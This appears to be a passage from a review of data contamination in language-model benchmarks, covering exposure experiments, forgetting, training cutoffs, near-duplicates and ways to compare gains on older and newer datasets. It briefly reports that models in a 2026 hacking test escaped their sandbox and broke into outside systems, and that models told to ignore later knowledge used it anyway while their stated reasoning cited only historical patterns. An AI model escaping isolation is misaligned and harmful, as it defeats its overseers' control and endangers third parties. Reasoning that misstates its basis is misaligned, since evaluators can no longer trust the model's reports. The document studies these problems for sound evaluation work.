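Real exposure ranges from exact copies of a test set to other text of the same kind. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024) compared several forms in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, using GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019. They continued its pretraining on test examples, either unchanged or altered, then fine-tuned it on ordinary training examples and tested it. They repeated each run, replacing the test examples with an equal number of other examples from the same dataset.

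The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers on SQuAD, which asks questions about Wikipedia passages, and on the Children's Book Test (CBT), a multiple-choice test. With fine-tuning alone, the model scored 42% on SQuAD and 19% on CBT.

| Form of the extra text | SQuAD, test examples | SQuAD, other examples | CBT, test examples | CBT, other examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 53 | 52 | 52 | 44 |
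| Copies scattered among web text | 53 | 52 | 51 | 43 |
| Passage removed | 39 | 45 | 47 | 41 |
| Answers rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 53 | 51 | 50 | 49 |
| Question format changed | 48 | 51 | 51 | 50 |
| Passage padded with extra text | 54 | 53 | 49 | 50 |

Training on exact copies of the test set appears to add 11 points on SQuAD and 33 on CBT compared with fine-tuning alone, but only about 1 and 8 compared with training on other examples from the same dataset. Most of the gain therefore came from training on that kind of example, which doesn't require seeing the test set. On three summarisation datasets, the difference in scores between training on test examples and training on other examples was mostly within one standard deviation.

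The "other examples" play the same role as a benchmark's training portion, and here they were often nearly as useful as the test set. Task contamination alone could therefore raise a gain from augmentation almost as much as exposure to the test answers would.

The form of the text also mattered. Training on questions and answers without their passages left the SQuAD score below that of fine-tuning alone, perhaps because the text looked too different from the test. Answers rewritten by GPT-3.5 raised scores nearly as much as the originals. Palavalli and colleagues added all of this text late in training, when it may have an unusually strong effect.

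Exact wording matters more when the model has to write out a long answer. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 344 million parameters with 0 to 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. Scores stayed near the baseline up to ten copies and jumped to the maximum at around 100. But the exposed models had memorised particular solutions and learned no mathematics that transferred. When the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, these models did no better than unexposed ones, which solved almost none.

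The Hubble results partly agree. Models trained on paraphrases of questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, could not answer the originals. Models trained on WinoGrande questions in one format did worse on those questions in another format than on unseen questions. But models trained on reworded biographies could still supply the personal details, and Zhang and Stadie's treatment twin used outcomes from the news-style documents it was trained on. Models seem to handle rewording better for simple facts than for test questions, though none of these studies compared the two directly.

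This matters for augmentation because requests for new training examples rarely repeat a benchmark's wording. They also tend to use a fairly high temperature to get varied output. Schaeffer and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily exposed models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for models trained on ten copies or fewer. For the largest model trained on 316 copies, the same change reduced accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens. Table rows and short labelled sentences are closer in length to the shorter solutions, so a high temperature may give less protection against memorisation there.

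### How later training weakens early exposure

A test set may appear early in a model's training data, followed by a great deal of other text. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) studied this case in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* They used a mix of seven benchmarks, adding some questions to the training data up to 144 times and holding out 10,000 others. They measured training length against the Chinchilla rule, a guideline of about 20 training tokens per parameter. Many recent models are trained on ten or more times that amount.

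Exposure raised scores substantially in models trained for the length the rule recommends. A model with 1.6 billion parameters correctly answered 52% of the unseen questions, 68% of those it had seen four times and 95% of those it had seen 144 times. The effect shrank with longer training. For a model with 124 million parameters, twelve copies of the questions raised the score by 18 points at twice the recommended length but had no measurable effect at fifteen times the recommended length.

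To find out why, Bordt and colleagues planted the questions in one early stretch of training and tracked the small model from there. Its advantage on the planted questions peaked and then declined. After further training on fresh text for five times the recommended length, it was no more accurate on questions it had seen 144 times than on new ones. When the later training repeated the same 100 million tokens, however, the decline stopped before the advantage had disappeared, so forgetting apparently depends on new material.

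The same thing happened in a larger model, OLMo-7B. Inserting four copies of each of four benchmarks partway through its training raised accuracy by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. Two benchmarks no longer showed a significant effect, and the other two kept a gain of about 2 points.

Part of the explanation is weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks all of a model's weights slightly at every training step. If γᵢ is the learning rate at step i and λ is the strength of the decay, the share of an old update that directly remains is the product of the later shrinkages:

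remaining share = Π (1 − γᵢλ)

In the small model, forgetting was faster than this product implies. Assuming this also holds for large models, Bordt and colleagues estimate that OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. These estimates come from the training settings, and no one has tested them by planting data in models of that size.

Forgetting may also be less complete than the first experiments suggested. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the test and again found substantial forgetting, but 144 copies still had a significant effect after the same amount of further training. The smallest number of copies also had a significant effect, while the numbers in between did not, which suggests that some of these small remaining effects are noise.

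The timing of exposure matters too. In the Hubble experiments, a 1-billion-parameter model that saw the planted text only in the first quarter of training had not memorised it by the end, while one that saw it only in the last quarter memorised more than one that saw it throughout. Bordt and colleagues found the strongest effect when questions were spread evenly over training. A famous benchmark copied across many websites is probably spread through training in this way. A table posted once is easier to forget, so knowing that a dataset is older than the cutoff is little help in judging how much of it the model retains.

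"Forgotten" in these experiments means only that the scores no longer differ. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* shows that the difference can return. Kocyigit and Yildirim planted five copies of a mathematics test and a programming test in the first 2 billion of 25 billion training tokens, using four models with up to 4 billion parameters. The exposed models' advantage rose sharply and then faded almost to zero. After the researchers gave the exposed and clean models the same further training on clean data, the gap reopened to more than 2 percentage points in nearly every case.

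The kind of gap that reopened depended on the training method. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked answers, the exposed models were ahead only on the planted tests, so the gap reflected inflated scores. After reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, they were also somewhat ahead on related tests that had not been planted, so part of the gain carried over to other tests. The reported margins of error leave out variation between training runs, which could matter for gaps this small.

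Further training can also reduce the advantage from exposure. *Contamination Means Overestimation?* (2025), a study of models that write and process code, found that fine-tuning on up to 100,000 examples removed the advantage. It was still visible after a few passes over 500 examples, or with no fine-tuning. Schaeffer and colleagues found that fine-tuning on MATH's training problems improved the model's predictions of the test solutions if it had seen fewer than ten copies of the test set, and worsened them if it had seen more. They suggest that the heavily exposed models were learning to solve problems in general while losing the solutions they had memorised.

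Light fine-tuning may make memorised answers easier to retrieve, while heavier fine-tuning overwrites them. But these studies used small models and different measures, and commercial models go through far more elaborate training after pretraining. Knowing exactly how often a benchmark appeared in a commercial model's pretraining data would not be enough to work out how much that exposure raised the model's score.

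## Making sure the test data came after the training data

To test a commercial model on data it cannot have memorised, researchers need to know when the model's training data ended and when the test data first became public, but both dates are often unclear.

### When the training data ended

Most developers publish a cutoff date for each model, known as the stated cutoff, to tell users how current the model's knowledge is. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that this date doesn't guarantee that developers left all later data out of training, because they don't publish it to help researchers separate test data from training data.

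A model's effective cutoff is the date at which its knowledge runs out, judged from its answers or predictions. *Dated Data* (2024) estimated it separately for each source, such as Wikipedia, by measuring how well the model predicts versions of that source from different dates. The date of the version it predicts best is the effective cutoff. For many models this date was far from the stated cutoff, partly because web crawls also contain older copies of pages and partly because of problems in removing duplicates.

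The table compares the cutoff dates given by developers with those measured in *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a test of what models know about financial events in each month. The measured cutoff is the first month in which a model's knowledge has fallen to a steady low level.

| Model | Released | Stated cutoff | Measured date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 |
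| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | March 2026 (January 2025 for some subjects) | March 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | February 2025 for reliable knowledge, July 2025 for training data | February 2025 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | October 2026 | none for the whole model | June 2026 |
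| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | none | March 2026 |

For Claude Haiku 4.5, the measured date matches the end of its reliable knowledge, but its training data ran five months longer. A dataset published in April 2025 would count as post-cutoff if judged by the measured date, although Anthropic could have trained the model on it. A test dataset's release date therefore needs to be compared with the date the training data ends.

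Both OpenAI models had information about events after their stated cutoffs. OpenAI also says it collected some of GPT-6 Astra's training data as late as 6 August 2026, more than three months after the cutoff it gives users.

Some developers don't state an overall training cutoff, so researchers have to rely on estimates. For one Qwen model, *Re-Search* (2026) used the December 2024 cutoff from *HindsightBench* (2026), an audit that infers cutoffs from models' behaviour. *HindsightBench* estimated a cutoff of July 2025 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. That is two months later than the only date in DeepSeek's own summary, but DeepSeek's date applies to only part of the training data.

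A model can also have more than one cutoff, because developers train it in stages. Suppose a model's pretraining data end in September 2025, but the data for its later training, called post-training, run to May 2026. A dataset from January 2026 then comes after the pretraining cutoff but before the post-training cutoff.

Post-training data can contain benchmark questions. For *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's public training data. They found that the data for reinforcement learning, the last training stage, contained exact copies of about half of the ZebraLogic benchmark's 1,000 logic puzzles. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage. Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused the rise, although reinforcement learning could also have improved the model's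 reasoning.

The safest date to start test data from is the release of the exact model version, since most developers don't change a version's weights afterwards. *ECP-Bench* (2026) instead relies on stated cutoffs. The latest cutoff among its models is December 2025, for GPT-5.5, so its test data start on 1 January 2026. *ECP-Bench* concludes that no model could have memorised these data, which is too confident without a margin of several months, given how far GPT-5.6 Sol's knowledge extended past its stated cutoff.

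### Probing a cutoff

Li and colleagues' procedure is a good example of how to measure a cutoff. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, about events that were hard to predict, such as an interest-rate decision. The model answers each question three times without any documents to consult. If its accuracy drops significantly over time, they fit a curve that starts flat at a high level, falls in a straight line, and then stays flat at a low level.

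They repeated the whole procedure on 1,000 resampled sets of questions to see how stable each date was. For GPT-6 Astra, 97% of the repeats gave June 2026. For GPT-5.6 Sol, only 33% did, and most of the others gave dates between March and June, which are still later than its stated cutoff.

Later questions might be harder, so four Qwen2.5 models released before the test period answered them too. Their accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points between the first and last four months of GPT-6 Astra's test period, while Astra's fell by 50. Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy fell by only 10 points, compared with about 4 for the Qwen models, so the evidence for its measured cutoff date is weaker.

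*Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a way to check a training cutoff without asking the model questions. The model reads Classical Chinese, and its training text is supposed to end in 1840. The researchers gave it a history of events from 1645 to 1911, compiled after 1840, and measured how poorly it predicted the text for each year compared with a modern model. By this measure, its predictions were 38% to 39% worse for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820. General-purpose models without the 1840 cutoff showed almost no change. But other models of older texts also did 9% to 20% worse, even when their training data didn't stop at 1840, so a drop alone doesn't prove that a model's training data end where they should.

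A measured cutoff applies only to the subject the questions cover. GPT-5.6 Sol's cutoff was March 2026 on English questions about US markets and June on Chinese questions about Chinese markets, so neither date can be assumed for medical records. A model may also know a few facts from after the point where its knowledge falls to the low level. A probe can therefore show that training data continued past a stated cutoff, but not that the data ended by a particular date. For weak models, a probe may find nothing. Li and colleagues detected no significant decline for the small Qwen3.5-4B, and three of the 15 models in the HindsightBench audit recalled too little for it to measure a cutoff.

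Asking the model for its cutoff is much less reliable. The answer from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, was September 2021, while *LLMLagBench* (2025) measured a cutoff of September 2023. *LLMLagBench* lists OpenAI's stated date as July 2024, but *Re-Search* lists it as June 2024, so published dates need checking too.

A model may decline to answer questions that it could answer correctly. When GPT-6 Astra had to choose an answer to questions about January to September 2026, it was right 53.8% of the time. When it was allowed to answer "I don't know", it did so for 96.4% of the same questions.

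Researchers also can't make old data a fair test by telling a model to ignore what it learned later. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), models given this instruction answered a question about a Russia–Ukraine ceasefire correctly every time, and their written reasoning cited only historical patterns. They did far worse on a similar ceasefire question from after their real training cutoff. The instruction changed their explanations, but they evidently still used what they knew to answer.

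### Information from other models and the web

A model can learn about events after its pretraining cutoff by training on another model's output. If a developer pretrains a model on text up to 2024 and then fine-tunes it on answers from a model with a 2026 cutoff, those answers may contain facts or benchmark items from 2025. The same problem arises in data augmentation, where a downstream model trains on a language model's output. A model's effective cutoff is therefore the latest cutoff among all the models that wrote, labelled or filtered its training data.

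A model that can search the web may find a benchmark and its answers online during the test, whatever its training cutoff. Angulo and colleagues call contamination that happens during the test "acquired". The answers may also be in the test environment, such as in the version history of a code project that the model is asked to repair. A system prompt, the hidden instructions that a provider adds to each conversation, can also mention recent events.

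The main safeguards are to cut off network access and to read the record of what the model did. Angulo and colleagues don't count telling the model not to look for answers as a safeguard. Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, models in a test of hacking ability escaped their restricted environment and broke into outside systems.

Questions about each month's events can help reveal hidden web search, because a model with web access in October 2026 should do about as well on questions about September as on those about March. When Li and colleagues ran the two OpenAI models that October through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, accuracy still dropped sharply for the most recent months. Web search is therefore unlikely to explain why both models knew about events after their stated cutoffs.

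### When the test data became public

A dataset's release date can be much later than the date its contents became public. Suppose researchers collect 2016 reviews of films from 2015, pay annotators in 2026 to mark each review as sincere or sarcastic, and release the dataset that November. The labels and the release date come after every current model's training cutoff, but anyone could have trained a model on the reviews during the past decade.

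How much this matters depends on the labels. The sarcasm labels are new, and Kocyigit and colleagues found in their translation experiments that exposure to text without its answers raised scores only slightly. If the task were to predict each reviewer's star rating, the labels would also be ten years old and probably on the same web page as the text, so the dataset should count as pre-cutoff.

*Puzzling-Bench* (2026) is an example of a new dataset made mostly of older text. It appeared in November 2026 and contains 23,777 puzzles previously posted online. Only 254, about 1%, date from May 2026 or later. The study gives every puzzle's posting date, so others can pick out the recent ones. It counts those 254 puzzles as post-cutoff for six of its nine models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Sol's training data may run into the spring of 2026, so it may include some of the 139 puzzles from May.

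Event dates can mislead because information about an event may appear after it or before it. Economic figures for September may not appear until October, and Li and colleagues assign such facts to the month of publication. But a film that opens in January has usually had trailers, cast lists and interviews online for months. ECP-Bench, which tests models on promoting entertainment, could have this problem with titles from early 2026.

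New questions may also draw on old sources. Angulo and colleagues call this derivative contamination, and give the example of a private genetics benchmark based on published case reports. Nobody has leaked the questions, but a model may have been trained on the reports and memorised which gene caused each patient's disease. Keeping the benchmark private doesn't prevent this, because the answers were public before anyone wrote the questions.

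### Near-duplicates

Developers usually remove benchmark items from training data by searching for matching strings of words. This method misses items with the same content in different words, such as a programming exercise with a new story or a solution in another programming language. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for such items in all of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and 1% of its base training data.

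They used a separate model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For each benchmark problem, they took the 100 training texts with the closest embeddings and had a language model judge whether any was a duplicate. Tasks counted as duplicates if they were equivalent or if one contained the other.

Every problem in MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises, had at least one duplicate. So did 77.5% of the competition problems in CodeForces, although the researchers found duplicates for only 28.4% when they checked just the single closest text. A fuller search would probably find more. The researchers found no duplicates for the murder mysteries in MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, so the problem varies greatly between benchmarks.

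Training on reworded problems can raise scores. When the researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the MuSR mysteries, its accuracy rose from 66% to about 87% on that half and by about as much on the other half. Its score on a different detective benchmark hardly changed. The model seems to have learned how to handle MuSR's kind of mystery, rather than just the answers to particular ones. Training on reworded puzzles didn't help on ZebraLogic.

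In a more realistic experiment, 500 of 10,000 fine-tuning examples were reworded mysteries. Olmo 3 then scored 66.4% on the mysteries it had seen in reworded form and 54.4% on the others, while a model fine-tuned without them scored 50.0% overall. When the experiment was repeated with a Qwen model, the gain on the other mysteries disappeared. The researchers based the 5% share of reworded mysteries on how common duplicates of MBPP exercises were, so it may be too high for benchmarks with longer or more unusual problems.

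A new test item is "unseen" only in the sense that the model can't have trained on that exact item. It may still have trained on an equivalent one. Some duplicates arise independently, as they easily could with simple programming exercises. Next year's exercises will have such duplicates too, so the help they give carries over to new data and counts as transferable knowledge. Other duplicates are made by rewording a benchmark. These inflate the model's score on that benchmark, and the inflation should be largely absent on a post-cutoff dataset.

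### Where to find clean data

The safest source of test data is a new measurement, such as a survey or a set of sensor readings collected after the model's release. New measurements are expensive, and the resulting data may differ from older benchmarks in subject and difficulty. The data remains uncontaminated only for models trained before its publication.

An easier option is to take new records from a source that keeps publishing. Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, do this with news, fiction, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and computer code. For July 2026, they had 7,000 texts after removing near-duplicates within the collection. They used these to test 80 base models, which are models not trained to follow instructions.

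The test measures how well a model predicts the new text. A good predictor can also compress text, because likely words need shorter codes. If p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it, the length of the compressed text in bits is

B = −Σ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

and the compression rate is

100 × B / (8 × number of bytes)

A 1,000-byte article takes up 8,000 bits uncompressed. If a model encodes it in 480 bits, the compression rate is 6%, about what the best model in the study achieved overall.

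Models that compressed new technical text better also tended to score higher on MMLU, an older test of academic knowledge. The rank correlation was −0.88, negative because lower compression rates are better. MMLU evidently still ranks these models in roughly the right order. Its scores could still be inflated, since raising every model's score by the same amount would leave the order unchanged.

Researchers also need labels to measure an augmentation gain, and some of these sources provide them. Scientific papers, for example, often come with a subject category. Tan and colleagues warn that some "new" texts may be copies of older ones, and that publication dates and cutoffs may be incomplete. Once a collection is public, later models may also be trained on it. If a source keeps releasing new records, the model may already know its earlier ones very well, as it may with the bike-share and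 bus services in the June 2026 tables.

Live benchmarks add dated items on a schedule, so researchers can select those from after a model's cutoff. LiveCodeBench does this with programming problems, and FinCutBench with financial questions. The usable part is often small because new models come out so often. Puzzling-Bench tested models on only 56 of the recent puzzles. If a model gets about half of them right, the margin of error is roughly 13 percentage points either way, which could hide substantial score inflation.

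Access-restricted data, like the medical records in Seedat and colleagues' experiments, can stay out of training sets for longer, and are often the only choice for tables about people. Hod, Rosenblatt and Stoyanovich mention in *Do You Really Need Public Data?* (2025) that a project to release Israeli birth records found only one openly available birth dataset in the world to prepare with. But restrictions make it hard for others to check a result, and they don't always work, since the PsyTAR posts still appeared in a public training corpus.

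Data from any of these sources can leak through the experiment itself. Sending data to a commercial model gives its provider a copy, and the terms of the account determine whether the provider may train later models on it. A pipeline that generates training examples usually includes real labelled rows in its prompts, and if the model also makes the predictions, it receives the test inputs too. A private dataset could then end up in the training data of the provider's next model without ever having been on the web. Researchers can avoid this by running an open-weight model on their own computers.

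### Writing new items to match an old dataset

Another option is to write new items that resemble an existing benchmark as closely as possible. If the two sets are equally hard, a model that does better on the old one has probably benefited from exposure to it. In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) call such a new set a retro-holdout. They wrote one, without help from language models, for part of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

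The new questions had to pass four checks. In each, a p-value below 5% would have meant that the two sets were detectably different.

| Check | Result | If the sets were identical | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy for three models from before TruthfulQA | 1.2 to 3.3 points | 0 | at least 50% |
| A trained classifier tells old questions from new | 53.7% correct | 50% | 47.4% |
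| People pick the new question out of three | 31.3% correct | 33.3% | at least 50% |
| Similarity of meaning within each set | old questions slightly more alike | equally alike | about 7% |

Haimes and colleagues then tested 20 models on both sets, and some scored up to 16 percentage points higher on the original questions. The gap was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B. In an earlier study, models had to fill in missing answer options from TruthfulQA. Of these three, Mistral reproduced the most and GPT-3.5 the least, the reverse of their order here. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but how much a model can recite may be a poor guide to how much its score has risen.

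Passing the checks doesn't prove the sets are equally hard. For two of the three older models, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy was about 8 points, so the check could have missed a difference large enough to explain some of the smaller gaps. Those models were also much weaker than the ones under test, and questions that are equally hard for a weak model may not be for a strong one. But the gap may also understate the effect of exposure. If training on the original questions helps with similar new ones, as it did with the MuSR mysteries, scores on both sets will rise.

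GSM1k is a set of new school mathematics problems written to match GSM8K, and models' accuracy was up to 13% lower on it. Haimes and colleagues found that GSM1k fails their checks, so differences between the two sets of problems may explain some of that drop.

Retro-holdouts also go out of date. Parts of this one were online from 1 January 2024, so it is valid only for models with earlier cutoffs, which excludes all current models. Some benchmarks can't be matched at all. TruthfulQA chose its other questions by keeping those that a particular version of GPT-3 got wrong, and that version is no longer available. Classic tables such as the iris data are older than any large language model, so there is no language model from before their release with which to compare the difficulty of the original and the retro-holdout. That comparison would have to use conventional learners trained from scratch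 on each set.

### What to record

The dates belong to a pair of one model and one dataset, so evaluators need to record them for each pair.

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, how it was accessed and on which days | Providers can update a model without changing its name |
| Release date of that version | The training data can't be later |
| Stated cutoffs for pretraining and post-training | They can be months apart |
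| Measured cutoff, with the method and subject | It may reveal later training data |
| Other models that wrote, labelled or filtered training data, with their cutoffs | Later information can arrive through their output |
| Search, tools and system prompt during the test | The model may find answers or recent facts |
| Dates of the events, text, labels and dataset release | The contents may be older than the dataset |
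| First public copy of the inputs, and of the inputs with labels | Exposure to both together raises scores most |
| Source material and earlier records from the same source | New items may repeat old information |
| Searches for copies and near-duplicates, and where | Most searches cover only part of the training data |
| Who has received the data, and on what terms | A provider may train its next model on them |

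Evaluators will often be unable to fill in every row. Angulo and colleagues propose a disclosure form that accepts "unknown" as an answer, and giving that answer is better than claiming without evidence that the data are clean. They also had two people check 41 model releases and evaluation papers. None addressed all five kinds of contamination in their scheme, although the two checkers often disagreed on individual judgements.

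For GPT-6 Astra, data that first became public after the model's release on 3 September 2026 are post-cutoff, provided the model has no access to search. Data from before 30 April are pre-cutoff. The status of datasets from between those dates is uncertain, so an age comparison should leave them out or report them separately.

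## Comparing gains on older and newer datasets

Once researchers have settled the dates, they mark the dataset in each pairing of language model and dataset as pre-cutoff or post-cutoff, and set aside any pair they can't place. If the downstream learner is a pretrained language model, such as BERT, they check its cutoff too, because it may also have seen the test data.

The researchers then measure the augmentation gain on each dataset against a fixed baseline, ideally one with a training set of the same size, as in the patent experiment. The number of real examples should also match across datasets, because gains tend to shrink as that number grows. A study with 20 real examples per old benchmark and 200 per new one would probably find smaller gains on the new ones, regardless of what the model had memorised.

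The last step is to average the gains in each group and subtract:

gap = (mean gain on pre-cutoff datasets) − (mean gain on post-cutoff datasets)

### An invented example

Suppose a pipeline has the following average accuracies, in per cent.

| Datasets | Without the language model | With it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 70 | 78 | 8 |
| Newer | 66 | 69 | 3 |
| Difference | 4 | 9 | 5 |

The final score is 9 points lower on the newer datasets than on the older ones (69% against 78%). The learner does 4 points worse on the newer datasets even without the language model's help, so memorisation by the model cannot explain that part of the drop. Comparing gains instead of final scores removes those 4 points and leaves a gap of 5 points.

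Raw scores can also hide a difference in gains. If the newer datasets were easier, and accuracy on them rose from 75% to 78%, the two groups would have the same final score, but the gain would still be 8 points on the older datasets and 3 on the newer ones.

Economists use the same calculation, called difference-in-differences, to estimate the effects of policies. Here it relies on the strong assumption that the language model would have helped equally on both groups of datasets if it had memorised nothing. The baseline scores can't confirm this, because they only show how hard the datasets are for the learner on its own.

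### Room for improvement

The size of a gain depends partly on the baseline, since a learner that already scores 95% can't gain 8 points. Baseline differences don't explain the gap in the example, because the newer datasets left more room for improvement (34 points, compared with 30) and the gain was still smaller. Augmentation removed 27% of the baseline's errors on the older datasets and only 9% on the newer ones.

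Now suppose accuracy on the newer datasets rose from 92% to 95%. The gain is still 3 points and the gap is still 5. But augmentation now removes 38% of the errors, a larger share than on the older datasets, and the gap in points could come entirely from the newer datasets having few errors left to remove.

The highest achievable score may also be well below 100%. If the annotators of the newer datasets often disagreed, perhaps no learner could score above 70%, and a rise from 66% to 69% would be three quarters of the possible improvement. Researchers can roughly estimate the limit by training the same learner on all the real examples available, though some of Seedat and colleagues' augmented learners passed that score. If the older datasets show a larger gain in points but a smaller gain as a share of the possible improvement, or the reverse, the comparison doesn't support a conclusion about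 memorisation.

### What could explain the 5 points

| Possible cause | How it could produce the gap |
|---|---|
| Inflation | The model saw the older datasets and passes on rows, labels or column statistics from them |
| Difficulty drift | The newer tasks are harder in a way that makes generated examples less useful |
| Recency or question wording | The model knows the older period better, or the newer tasks use less familiar phrasing |
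| A different mix of datasets | The older group is mostly film reviews and the newer group mostly medical records |
| Lack of room | The baseline is closer to its limit on the newer datasets |
| Tuning | Researchers developed their prompts and filters on the older benchmarks |
| Chance | The newer group is small, and gains vary a lot between datasets |

Several of these can occur together and cancel out. For example, the gap could be zero because 5 points of inflation on the older datasets are offset by newer datasets that happen to suit augmentation better. The gap also measures only the difference in inflation between the two groups. If the model trained on reworded copies of the newer tasks, both gains contain some inflation and the gap understates it.

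### The early studies

The early comparisons of older and newer datasets scored language models' own answers rather than gains from augmentation. In 2023, Li and Flanigan tested 12 models, five from OpenAI's GPT-3 series and seven open ones, on 16 classification datasets, which made 192 model-dataset pairs. In 136 pairs, the dataset came out before the developers collected the model's training data, and in the other 56 it came out afterwards.

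Li and Flanigan's baseline was the score from always choosing the most common label. If 70% of the sentences in a dataset are neutral, answering "neutral" every time scores 70%. They counted how often a model beat this baseline, so that a few datasets with very large differences would not dominate the result. Models beat it significantly more often on datasets released before their training cutoff, both with and without examples in the prompt.

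To check for difficulty drift, they left out tasks known to be hard for language models and looked at conventionally fine-tuned models' scores on the rest. Release year explained almost none of the variation in those scores (R² = 0.001, where 1 would mean all of it). This is some evidence against drift, but with only 16 datasets, the result is also compatible with a real trend that explains up to about a quarter of the variation. The fine-tuned models had also learned from each dataset's training examples, so their scores don't show how hard the task is for a model that has seen none.

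Another problem with the pooled comparison is that the four models with the oldest training data account for 28 of the 56 post-cutoff pairs but only 36 of the 136 pre-cutoff pairs. If those models were also the weaker ones, the post-cutoff results would look worse even without contamination. Li and Flanigan partly dealt with this by comparing older and newer datasets within each model, and the difference remained significant.

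The model beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin in only one of the 51 post-cutoff pairs where it could not write examples of the task when asked. The study excluded five other pairs, all involving later GPT-3 models, because the model could write such examples. One of the datasets in those pairs, FOMC, contains statements about US monetary policy. Its creators had tried it on GPT-3 before releasing it, so OpenAI may have collected it that way. But the test for exposure accepted any examples of the task, including ones that matched nothing in the dataset, so a capable model could pass it without having seen the data. The exclusions may therefore have removed some legitimate successes.

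The figure also describes models with training data from 2019 to 2022. Current models can do well on new data, as they did on the six post-cutoff tables in *Variable names provide priors*.

### Using the number of public copies

*To the Cutoff... and Beyond?* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) avoids comparing unrelated datasets by using two websites that have each published the same kind of problem for many years. Codeforces, a programming contest site, provided 6,693 problems from before the September 2021 cutoff of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, and 1,378 from after it. Project Euler, a site for mathematical puzzles, provided 765 from before the cutoff and 72 from after it.

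They also measured how widely each problem had spread by counting mentions of its name or number in public code on GitHub. A model that has memorised solutions should do better on problems with many public copies, but only if the problems were released before the cutoff, because copies of later problems could not have been in its training data.

An earlier version of the study, *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023), sets out the regression. If π is the probability that the model's program passes a test case, the model is

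log(π / (1 − π)) = a + b × difficulty + c × copies + post × (a′ + b′ × difficulty + c′ × copies)

Here "difficulty" is the website's own rating, "copies" is the GitHub count, and "post" is 0 for problems from before the cutoff and 1 for later ones. The effect of copies is therefore c before the cutoff and c + c′ after it. Contamination should make c positive, c′ negative and their sum close to zero.

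The design accounts for the possibility that popular problems have more conventional solutions, which would make them easier for any model. That should raise the pass rate on both sides of the cutoff, so the effect would appear in c and leave c′ near zero.

GPT-4's pass rate on Codeforces rose with the number of copies for problems released before the cutoff, but not for those released after it, and the difference between the two effects was statistically significant. Roberts and colleagues conclude that Codeforces problems had contaminated GPT-4. They acknowledge that the problems changed in many ways over the years, but think the effect is too large for these changes to explain. However, they counted the copies in July 2023, when the newest problems had had little time to spread. If the counts vary less for problems released after the cutoff, any effect among those problems is harder to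 detect.

On Project Euler, the models had to give the final answer without running any code. GPT-4 solved some of the older problems and none of the 72 newer ones. Roberts and colleagues infer some memorisation mainly because it solved any at all, since people normally need a program to find these answers. Its failure on the newer problems adds less evidence than it seems to, because a model with a true success rate of 4% would still fail all 72 about one time in 20.

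The idea could also apply to augmentation. For example, researchers could count the public notebooks that use each table and check whether the gain rises with that number for pre-cutoff tables only. This would be more informative than age alone, because a model is much less likely to have memorised an old table that hardly anyone copied.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent comparisons disagree about how much age matters, partly because they split the data in different ways. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) reports the largest differences. It asked 15 models to estimate the probability of events from a prediction market. For 11 of them, some of the 208 questions in the main set had been settled before the model's training cutoff. All 11 were more accurate on those questions than on later ones, by 5 to 26 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, was right on 69.9% of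 the 156 earlier questions and 44.2% of the 52 later ones.

Douven also assembled 94 questions that were settled after every model's cutoff, 48 of them from the main set. The models ranked quite differently on these questions. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from second to ninth, and the much smaller LLaMA 3.1 8B rose from 14th to sixth. The rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.53.

The advantage of the large commercial models shrank too. Douven averaged the forecasts of the ten cloud models and, separately, those of five small models that run on an ordinary computer. The small models' Brier score was 35.8% higher (worse) than the cloud models' on the full set, but only 8.9% higher on the 94 later questions. Almost all of the change came from the cloud models, whose score rose from 0.254 to 0.312, while the small models' score barely changed (0.345 and 0.340). This is evidence against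 the simplest form of difficulty drift, in which the later questions are harder for all models. But most of the cloud models had later cutoffs, so recency could produce the same pattern.

Douven repeated the calculation with only the 48 later questions from the main set, and the difference was 13.4%. The 46 added questions are therefore unlikely to have caused the change, though other differences between earlier and later questions could have. Douven also warns that 94 questions are too few to rank individual models reliably and recommends 200 to 300, so some of the reshuffling in the new ranking is probably noise.

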